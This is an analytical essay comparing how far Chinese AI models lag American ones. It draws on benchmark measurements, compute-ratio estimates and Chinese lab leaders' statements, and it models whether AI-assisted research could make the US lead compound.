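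Z.ai has already fallen behind schedule for another reason. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but American labs have become better at preventing distillation, and one of the newspaper's sources said this partly caused the delay. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new limits on compute could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. If the source is right, at least one leading Chinese lab relied on the outputs of American models enough that losing them helped delay its own.

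On 23 November Z.ai instead released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. Chinese labs hope such efficiency will make up for missing chips, though Z.ai has an obvious interest in making this claim while its bigger model is late.

### Beijing could relieve the shortage faster than Huawei can

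The Chinese government partly controls the shortage through its own import limits. The 600,000 or so H200s reportedly awaiting import approval in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much processing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. That stock estimate may be too high, but even a quarter of it would provide almost as much processing power as this year's entire supply of the 950DT, Huawei's main training chip.

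Beijing wants to protect demand for Chinese chips, but that looks like a weak reason to avoid foreign ones at the moment, because Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. Xu gave a better reason in September when he said China could not depend on a supplier who agrees to sell it a chip today and refuses tomorrow. Two months later, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China without explanation.

Beijing also has a software reason to limit Nvidia imports. If labs could get as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, fewer would spend months adapting their models to Ascend, and Huawei would have fewer experienced customers when its output grew. Liang seems to accept this reasoning, since he buys Huawei's chips partly to support the ecosystem. But the policy would leave labs that need to train a model in early 2027 further behind US labs, and Beijing may let in more of the Hong Kong chips if overseas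 data centres stop serving Chinese labs in February.

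## How the estimates compare with outside measurements

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American models on a general index of ability. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In the spring, US government testers had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. All three results can be right because the tests used different models and tasks.

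### Three months on a general index

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured how long before the release of its weights (the model's learned numbers) a closed model on public sale had first scored as high.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. The leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

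The measured gap also depends on which release date is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October. Anthropic never publishes its weights, so it is fairer to compare the dates the two models went on sale, which were only 52 days apart.

A small difference in score can change this kind of measure a lot, because it matches each model to a particular American release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, 14 points below Kimi. That score matched only Claude Fable 5, from June, so Ergo's lag was 177 days, nearly twice Kimi's. Kimi's lag would have been just as long if it had scored 14 points lower, and possibly if it had scored even one point lower.

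Raschka also leaves out Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private. Including them could only shorten the Chinese lag, since the best Chinese model overall is at least as good as the best open one.

### Eight months in the US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI (2026) ran it on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for school exams. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is:

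chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model gets a higher ability score if it solves tasks that most other models fail. CAISI then rescaled the scores so that every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving any given task. V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

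DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI noted that DeepSeek's own test results would have put V4 level with American models only about two months old. The table shows why the choice of tests made such a difference.

| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (maths contest) | Yes | 96% | 96% | 0 |
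| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths contest) | Yes | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Drawn from a university's platform | 71% | 32% | 39 |

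DeepSeek may have trained on the public questions, which could explain some of the pattern, but the largest difference is on hacking challenges that CAISI took from an existing platform. The public maths and science tests are also too easy to separate these models, since both score at least 90%.

*How far behind are open models?*, a broader analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. If the private tests are also harder on average, the four-month difference again reflects difficulty as well as leaked or familiar questions on the public tests. Either way, the longer estimate is more useful to a buyer who wants difficult work done.

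CAISI isn't neutral, since the Trump administration directed it in its AI plan to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that it was running V4 properly. I find its estimate of eight months for V4 in April more convincing than DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six, but it is too old to describe the best Chinese models in December.

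### The same model can be two months or five months behind

How far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails American models depends on the test. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), when the model came out in July it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. On that test, China had no lag. On Raschka's index, the same model was 95 days behind. The British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the newest American models at hacking.

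Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a similar profile. Its general score matches that of an American model from September, but its hacking ability matches that of one from June. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three simulated computer networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights, the model was two months behind on the general index and about five months behind on these networks.

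Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months is also for cybersecurity, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index at the time was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) published that result on 23 October, the day Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale and before its weights were public. The figure therefore describes the best open model of early autumn and does not cover closed Chinese models.

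One likely reason for the longer lag in hacking is that breaking into a network takes many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%. They would look almost equal on a test of single steps, but on a task that needs 50 correct steps in a row, the first would succeed about 60% of the time and the second about 22%. AISI's results are consistent with this explanation. On 70 tests of narrow skills, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind, according to Import AI (2026), and the lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks. If this is the reason, Chinese models should also lag further on other long tasks, such as large programming projects.

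All of these figures are based on release dates, so they leave out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it and Moonshot had finished Kimi one month before, the two models would have been finished nearly four months apart, even though they were released 52 days apart.

### Whether the lag has changed since 2024

Epoch AI's longer series on Chinese models comes closest to the ideal measure, because it includes open and closed models on a single index. The average lag in that series is seven months, and the shortest is four. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have both come closer than that. But an average doesn't show a trend, so tracking one requires narrower, repeated measures.

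| Measure | Models | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, when the weights came out | Chinese open-weight flagships | 4.3 months (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 3.1 months (Kimi K3, July 2026), then 2.1 (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | All open-weight models | 3 months on average (2025) | 4 months on average (early 2026) |
| AISI's hacking tests | All open-weight models | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |

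The changes are small and don't all go in the same direction. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the clearest improvement. In December, the institute judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July. The lag on the Epoch index rose by a month. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models were closest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, so they had fallen further behind by the time of the analysis. CAISI's trend lines for the two countries were roughly eight months apart up to April 2026.

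I think the lag held roughly steady from early 2025 to the spring of 2026, and that Moonshot then cut it by a month or two on general tests. But two good releases from one company aren't much of a trend, and the lag is always shortest when a new Chinese model comes out.

There is less evidence for 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. But SemiAnalysis uses different tests for each period, because models eventually max out the old ones, so this gap can't be compared directly with the later one for Kimi. Raschka's index goes back to 2024, but the flagship he selects from that year is Meta's Llama 3.1, which was only 71 days behind. Open-weight models as a group were thus about as close to the frontier in July 2024 as in November 2026, though Chinese labs now make the best ones.

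The capability gap also seems to have held steady. Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at around seven points on its index in 2025 and eight points in early 2026. Epoch has not published a score for Kimi K3.1 Pro in its recent newsletters, but if the model matches Fable 5.1 on this index too, it would score 166. That would again be eight points behind Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). These numbers give little support to Tang Jie's suggestion in January that the gap might be widening, though they cover only released models.

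### Seven to ten times the compute

Estimates of the compute ratio agree more closely than estimates of the lag, at least when they count the same thing. In a late 2026 paper, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, the American think tank Institute for Progress projected that the top five American labs would have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese labs. It put the national ratio at about eight to one.

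| Estimate | What it counts | US compute divided by Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Bogaart and colleagues | AI chips delivered to each country since 2022 | About 7 |
| Dan Wang, November 2026 | National compute capacity | About 7 |
| Institute for Progress | National compute | About 8 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | National AI compute | About 9 |
| Institute for Progress | Top five labs in each country | About 10 |

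The first row comes from Epoch AI, which counted chip imports and found that 72% of the world's AI compute went to the United States and about 10% to China. In his piece for the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Wang also put the US lead at six to nine months.

The institute wants the American lead to grow, as its paper's title shows, and it has opposed selling China better chips. Parrack (2026) has nearly the opposite aim. He argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has a large enough advantage in compute to develop AI more slowly. The two still arrive at similar ratios, which is reassuring, although they may rely on some of the same data.

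Counting chips by country doesn't show who uses them. American and Chinese companies both use some of the 18% of compute that Epoch counts outside the two countries. If American companies used all of it, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be 90 to 10, or nine. If the two sides split it equally, the ratio would be 81 to 19, or a little over four. The real figure is probably much nearer to nine, but the chips Chinese labs rent abroad could easily account for the difference between two estimates.

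In an earlier forecast, the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If Washington instead allowed sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. Actual policy was between these two cases, since Washington licensed the older H200 but Beijing let few of them in.

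The ratio for chips each side makes itself is higher still. The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, estimates 2026 production at 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111. Epoch AI is less pessimistic about Huawei, but its estimate of under 4% of Nvidia's output still implies a ratio above 25.

No source gives the ratio of US to Chinese compute year by year on a consistent basis. If the United States has eight times as much compute as China, the ratio rises in any year when it adds more than eight times as much as China does. The ratio probably rose in 2026, because few H200s reached the mainland and Huawei made so little, unless Chinese companies rented a great deal of compute abroad.

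Lin Junyang's estimate of a 10- to 100-fold US lead looks too high for the two countries' total compute. The low end matches the ratio between the top labs. The high end makes sense only for a narrower measure, such as chip production or the compute left for research, which Lin was discussing at the time.

Liang Wenfeng's figure of a twentieth is too low to be China's share of compute if that share is an eighth or a tenth, but it could well be DeepSeek's. If the average top Chinese lab has a tenth of the compute of its American counterpart, a lab with a twentieth has half as much as its average Chinese peer. That is believable for DeepSeek, which is much poorer than ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent.

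These ratios also imply a lag in compute that is much longer than the lag in models. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year worldwide, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If America's total has grown at that rate, the United States had as much compute as China has now about 2.3 years ago:

2.5^2.3 ≈ 8

The best Chinese models are only three to eight months behind the best American ones, though Chinese labs are further behind in chips. They make up most of the difference by following American research and using chips more efficiently. Liang told investors that "we" were two years behind, which is close to the lag in chips and well above any measured lag in public models.

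### Which speakers were close

Kai-Fu Lee's usual estimates of around six months have mostly been close to outside measurements. His September 2024 figure agrees with SemiAnalysis's, and his estimates in the summer and autumn of 2026 were within the range of the outside tests. His latest figure, six to 12 months, is the easiest to check because it compares Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones, as Raschka did. It is two to four times Raschka's result, but its lower end fits Epoch's finding for cybersecurity.

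Lee's estimate of about 15 months, measured against Claude Fable 5, was less accurate. Fable 5 came out in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale four and a half months later, in October, and scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched Fable 5's sister model, Mythos 5, on AISI's networks. Fable 5 may still be ahead on harder tasks, but 15 months was far too long for anything these testers measured.

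Chi Zhang of Alibaba Cloud estimated the lag at 100 days, one of the more optimistic figures. Kimi K3 came out the next month with a lag of 95 days. Zhang's estimate would look much less accurate if the lag were measured on cybersecurity or by CAISI's tests.

Liang's estimate of one to two years is the hardest to judge. It is too long for the models the public could use in May, but he seems to have been comparing DeepSeek partly with unreleased American models, which no outsider has measured. There is also no outside measurement to compare with Lin's estimate of a 20% chance of leading. Zhang Yaqin's undated estimate of two to three months looks accurate for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

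| Date | Speaker | Stated lag | Nearest measured lag | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | Under 12 months, for 01.AI | None for 01.AI | No fair comparison |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai | Two years | About 7 months (DeepSeek V3, December 2024) | Probably too long, though the measurement is eight months later |
| September 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | 6 to 9 months | About 7 months (DeepSeek V3, December 2024) | Close |
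| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee | 3 months, in some core technologies | 4.3 months (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | No fair comparison, since R1 is a whole model |
| November 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee | 3 to 6 months | 3 months on Epoch's index; 6 to 10 on AISI's hacking tests | Close on general ability |
| January 2026 | Lin Junyang | None; 20% chance of leading | None | No fair comparison |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months, for V4's reasoning | 8 months (CAISI, five fields) | Probably too short |
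| May 2026 | Liang Wenfeng | One to two years, after several other figures | 8 months (CAISI, April) | Too long for public models; unknown for unreleased ones |
| After April 2026 | Kai-Fu Lee, to Capgemini | 6 to 9 months | 8 months (CAISI, April) | Close |
| June 2026 | Chi Zhang | 100 days | 95 days (Kimi K3, July) | Close on general ability |
| September 2026 | Kai-Fu Lee | About 6 months | 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity (Epoch AI, October) | Close, for cybersecurity |
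| October 2026 (published) | Zhang Yaqin | 2 to 3 months | 2.1 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November) | Close, but the date of the remark is unknown |
| November 2026 | Kai-Fu Lee | 6 to 12 months, for open-weight models | 3 months (Raschka, December); 6 to 7 in cybersecurity | Too long on general ability |

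## Whether AI-assisted research would make the US lead compound

Most outside tests since late 2024 have put the best Chinese models between two and ten months behind the best American ones. This gap could change if AI starts to do much of the research that produces better AI. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* sets out an argument that many people in Silicon Valley and Washington make. Better models speed up AI research, which leads to still better models, a process called recursive self-improvement. The lab with the best model gets the speed-up first. Running many AI researchers and their experiments also takes a lot of chips, and American labs have more of those. So the US lead would compound, growing because American labs were already ahead.

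This argument combines two predictions, that the capability gap will grow and that the lag in months will grow too. The first is much easier to defend.

### The gap can grow while the lag stays the same

Suppose the leader is 12 units of capability ahead, and both sides gain one unit a month, so the lag is 12 months. At month 0 the leader builds a model that doubles its research speed. The follower continues at one unit a month and builds an equally good model at month 12. In the first case below, this model doubles the follower's speed too. In the second, the follower has too few chips to use the model fully and reaches only 1.5 units a month.

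| | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's level | 12 | 36 | 60 | 84 |
| **Follower also doubles its speed** | | | | |
| Follower's level | 0 | 12 | 36 | 60 |
| Capability gap | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Lag in months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Scarce chips hold it to 1.5 units a month** | | | | |
| Follower's level | 0 | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| Capability gap | 12 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
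| Lag in months | 12 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

In the first case, the gap doubles and then stops growing. The lag stays at one year throughout, because the follower goes through everything the leader went through. In the second case, both the gap and the lag keep growing.

The lag depends on how fast the follower is moving now compared with how fast the leader was moving when it was at the same level:

growth in the lag per month = 1 − (follower's speed now ÷ leader's speed at that level)

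With scarce chips, that is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 2, or a quarter of a month every month.

Even repeated speed-ups would not by themselves make the lag grow. If the leader's speed doubled every year and the follower repeated each doubling 12 months later, the gap between them would grow from 12 units of progress to 24, 48 and 96, but the lag would still be 12 months. That lag might matter more to the follower, since a year would then separate two very different levels of technology. Anyone who predicts a longer lag, however, has to explain why the follower would get less out of the same AI than the leader did.

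### How much research AI agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on how far AI-assisted research has progressed. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code for running models.

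The benefit of using an agent grows faster than its success rate. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take the researcher three hours, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. With a success rate of 23%, this takes 2.8 hours on average, so the agent is hardly worth using. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, so the researcher does about 40% more work in the same time. At 80% it would take 1.1 hours, and the researcher would do nearly three times as much.

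These tasks are not a random sample of research. Staff presumably give agents work they expect them to manage, and much of a research project doesn't divide into pieces of a few hours. The agents were still a long way from running the whole process.

In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. SendTech Times' *China’s AI Labs Turn Self-Improving Models Into A Chip-Efficiency Test* reports that 130 Anthropic employees estimated the productivity gain from the company's Mythos model at about fourfold. But people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and three times as much research output needn't mean that models improve three times as fast.

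### Experiments still take chips

Even a very good AI researcher has to wait for results. If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the total gain:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share AI doesn't speed up + share it does ÷ how much it speeds that share up)

Suppose researchers at an American lab spend 40% of a project waiting for experiments to run and the other 60% on work such as coding and analysis. AI that made this work four times as fast would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.8, and even infinitely fast AI would speed it up by a factor of only 2.5. At a Chinese lab with fewer chips, waiting might take up 70% of the project. The same AI would speed up that project by a factor of only 1.3, and infinitely fast AI by 1.4.

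The bottleneck in experiments limits how fast the leader can go, which makes a runaway lead less likely. But it also means the lab with more chips gains more from the same AI, which is the best reason to expect the lag to grow.

Checking results can be very expensive too. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field up to 21 November, cites work in which verification took 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement. It concludes that evaluation, cost, computing power and safety still prevent AI from repeatedly improving itself without people.

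The agents also use chips. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. At $2 an hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, $2,400 would rent 50 chips for a day. A lab with 200 researchers who each used that much would need 10,000 chips, half of what DeepSeek had in May. The real number would be lower, perhaps by a lot, because list prices include profit and DeepSeek's models are much cheaper to run than OpenAI's. But the agents would still take up a noticeable share of the chips at a lab in DeepSeek's position, and the lab would also need chips for the experiments that the agents proposed.

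### Liang accepts the premise but not the conclusion

Liang Wenfeng agrees that AI can speed up AI research. In *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, the leaked and unconfirmed transcript of his May meeting with investors, he said that progress might therefore become non-linear later, but he didn't expect a critical point at which everything suddenly changes. He used the word "singularity" for the stage at which models develop their own successors, but said this would be a gradual and possibly long process.

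DeepSeek already plans its models with AI-assisted research in mind. Liang said the next model's first aim was to help DeepSeek's staff build the one after it, and its second was to be useful to everyone else. He thought this was the fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In The Low Down's translation, he said AI "isn't working autonomously yet" but is already very useful alongside people.

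He expected continual learning to come before self-improvement. Today's agents do a task well only if someone gives them complete instructions and background. He thought a model that could keep learning would greatly speed up DeepSeek's research and make the later steps much easier. Robots would come last, because AI could then do most of the work of developing them.

An investor asked whether human taste and intuition, which help researchers choose what to work on, would still matter. Liang replied that AI already had enough of both and lacked only continual learning. He gave the example that AI writes essays with good taste, but that isn't much evidence that it can choose good experiments.

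Liang does not conclude anywhere in the transcript that the US lead will compound, and several of his remarks suggest he expects the opposite. He wanted to cut the lag to six months or even three. He thought Anthropic's advantage in coding agents came from starting early and would soon disappear. He also expected the big models to end up much alike except in their cost, their timing and how pleasant they are to use. ChinaTalk observes that he didn't sound like someone racing against time, and that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over.

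His premises could still support the American conclusion. If AI speeds up research, and Chinese researchers learn less because they can run fewer experiments, the country with more chips should gain more from AI. In the worked example, a follower would have to gain 24 units to halve its 12-month lag within a year, or two a month from the start. That is the leader's new speed, and the follower would need it a year before it had built the model that made this speed possible.

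Liang had two possible ways around this. One was a larger share of the compute, since his target assumed that DeepSeek would have well over the twentieth it has now. The other was continual learning, which he thought a lab could discover with very few chips. If DeepSeek found a method first, its research would speed up first, and the compounding argument would favour China for a while.

### Chinese labs use AI to save chips

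Tang Jie's company, Zhipu, has gone furthest in describing its work as self-improvement. In September it raised 33.5 billion yuan and set aside 60%, about $3 billion, for self-improvement, according to ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). Zhipu plans to train its next model in environments that its current one has built, partly on data its models have generated and checked.

A week later Tang reported a first result. In two weeks, Zhipu's agent had roughly tripled the number of tokens that a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips could process when running GLM-5.3-Flash. One fix cut the time lost to moving data between chips from over 30% to under 1%. Tang said Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, but that "the smallest loop", in which the model improves the system that runs it, already existed. People still set the goals, built the tests and reviewed every risky change.

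He said the agent rarely got stuck on writing code. More often it didn't know why a change had made things worse, and testing the whole system took hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore gave it small, quick tests that showed which part had slowed down. 第一财经's *智谱创始人唐杰* (2026) adds that Zhipu can reuse each completed task to train the next model.

This method works well for code that runs models, because a computer can check in seconds or minutes whether new code still gives the right answer and runs faster. It is much harder to apply to the design of the model, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

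Faster serving could still free up many chips for research at a lab that has few. In the hypothetical from the discussion of the Beijing panel, the Chinese lab uses 90,000 of its 100,000 chips to serve customers, and the American lab uses 500,000 of its million. If both labs served the same customers three times as fast, the Chinese lab would have 70,000 chips for research instead of 10,000, and the American lab would have about 833,000 instead of 500,000. The American lab's advantage in research chips would fall from 50-fold to about 12-fold.

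Real gains would be smaller than the improvement Zhipu measured. Its baseline was the first version of a system on unfamiliar chips, where engineers would normally find a lot to fix anyway. Cheaper serving also tends to attract more customers, who would use some of the compute saved.

Other Chinese companies have made similar claims about kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out one type of calculation. According to SendTech Times, MiniMax said that its M3 model optimised a kernel in about 24 hours, a task that would take a human team up to two weeks. ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers built an agent that produced kernels twice as fast as those from earlier automatic methods. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max optimised kernels on the company's own chips. OpenAI's agents failed most often at code for serving models, which is close to the area where Chinese labs report their best results.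 The tasks may differ greatly in difficulty, though, and companies usually announce only their successes.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor way to compare the two countries. According to Qian, MiniMax said in February that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Anthropic said in May that Claude was writing over 80% of its code. If this share measured the speed of a lab's research, MiniMax would have been about level with Anthropic.

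### What Chinese lab leaders say about self-improvement and the lead

Chinese lab leaders now talk openly about self-improving AI, but they seldom say how it would affect the US lead. Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's MiMo models, said in March that she expected AI to be able to evolve by itself within one or two years, down from her earlier estimate of three to five. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). In September, 35 Chinese researchers described five levels of self-improving AI (reported in The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). None of these statements includes a forecast of how far behind the US China would be.

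*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported in November that Tang also called self-improvement a critical path to AGI that would create new risks for human oversight. That view leaves open which country will get there first. Tang had warned in January that the gap might be widening, but his argument then was about closed American models, not AI that does research.

Some Chinese AI executives think AI will improve itself in a way that would make the American advantage matter less. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that AI can't keep improving on a fixed body of human text and has to learn from the physical world. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described a similar process, in which a model acts in the world and learns from what happens. If they are right, a country with many factories and robots would have an advantage that a lab with many coding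 agents couldn't easily match. Self-improvement would also take longer, which would give China time to make more chips.

Qian points out that this theory suits a country with many factories and few chips, while the American theory suits a country with many chips. That convenience doesn't make either theory wrong. But Chinese labs aren't relying on robots alone. MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu have all invested heavily in coding agents, and Zhipu's September plan is mostly about software.

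State analysts have said more about the dangers of AI-assisted research than about its effect on the race with the US. In mid-November the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people didn't intend and threaten human survival, but the article didn't call for slower development.

### Reactions to Claude Mythos

The clearest Chinese predictions that the US lead would compound came from a technology publication and a consulting firm. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability. The company gave access only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software.

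ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates an argument from Founder Park, a Chinese publication for startup founders, that catching up might no longer be easy if the leading labs stop selling their best models. Trailing labs have been able to study and distil those models because anyone could pay to use them. Without access, they couldn't copy the outputs and would find it hard even to learn how the models solve problems. The author thought Chinese labs should hope that AI wasn't yet good enough for the "spiral" of AI-assisted research to begin.

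Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC predicted that members of Project Glasswing would share findings and improve their defences faster, while Chinese security companies would have to work alone. They thought the gap between generations of technology "may widen further" in areas such as finding unknown software flaws.

Tang Jie was more optimistic. In June he told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He was right by one measure, the British government's hacking tests, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot's model went on sale in October, six and a half months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos.

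Founder Park's argument depends on the best models staying closed, but Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, on general sale in June. Restricting Mythos therefore delayed Chinese labs by about two months at most. The argument may still hold in the longer term, since tighter protection against distillation has reportedly helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model.

| Expected effect on the US lead | Who | What they said |
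|---|---|---|
| It compounds or widens | Founder Park, April 2026 | Trailing labs lose their way of catching up if the best models stay closed |
| | IDC analysts in China, April 2026 | The gap in AI security may widen |
| A steady lag or catch-up | Liang Wenfeng, May 2026 | Aims for a lag of six months or three, which is a target, not a forecast |
| | Tang Jie, June 2026 | China will match Mythos by the end of the year |
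| They don't say | Luo Fuli, March 2026 | Self-evolving AI in one to two years |
| | Tang Jie, September 2026 | The smallest loop exists, but full self-improvement is far off |
| | Yao Shunyu | Self-improvement is a plain idea |
| | Wu Yongming and Zhang Peng | AI has to learn from the physical world |
| | *Qiushi*, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion could threaten human survival |

### Whether the follower gets the speed-up early

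The worked example assumes that the follower's research speeds up only once it has built a model as good as the leader's. But the follower may be able to use the leader's model much sooner. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but many programmers there use its coding tool anyway, according to ChinaTalk.

Suppose American labs sell the follower access to the leader's model at month 6, and the follower's speed doubles then. It reaches level 12 at month 9 instead of month 12. From then on the gap stays at 18 units instead of 24, so the sale cuts the follower's lag from 12 months to nine.

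Ideas also spread to followers who don't have access to the model, and AI agents could help them copy those ideas faster. However, if AI helps American labs make discoveries faster, each month of delay in copying them would leave followers further behind. The American labs would also have more reason to keep their methods secret.

Open-weight models speed up followers too, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says China's open approach leads to faster iteration among its labs. For example, Zhipu can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it to help develop its next GLM model. This helps weaker Chinese labs most. Moonshot gains much less because its own model is already the best open one, and the lag depends on the best Chinese lab. Moonshot does benefit when other labs use its model to find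 something new and publish it.

Beijing could also reduce this benefit. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If the limits led labs to stop publishing their weights, Chinese rivals would lose access too. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so Beijing had not blocked access to China's best models by then.

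### If American labs choose to slow down

The leader might also choose to move more slowly than it could. Kahn reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. TMTPost's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* describes similar signals from Anthropic that month, though according to its headline, real recursive self-improvement is still far off.

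In the first case of the worked example, the leader stops for six months from month 24 while the follower continues. The gap falls from 24 units to 12 by month 30. The lag stays at 12 months until month 36, when the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped, and then drops to six months. The pause therefore doesn't affect the lag until a year after it begins.

### Whether the lead has started to compound

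The lags measured so far can't show whether the US lead would compound. In the worked example, the lag is 12 months at month 12 whether or not chips hold the follower back, because the follower has only just reached the level at which the leader sped up. With a real lag of about six months, the two cases would start to differ about six months after American research sped up. In March, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than three-quarters of their research tasks, so any large speed-up probably came later. Tests in late 2026 could therefore only just have begun to show its effect on the lag.

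The capability gap should change sooner, since it starts to grow as soon as the leader speeds up. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between open and closed models seems to have stayed at about eight points from early 2026 to November. That is some evidence against a large American speed-up, but only for released models. American labs use their newest models in their own research before selling them, so a compounding lead would appear first in models that outsiders can't test.
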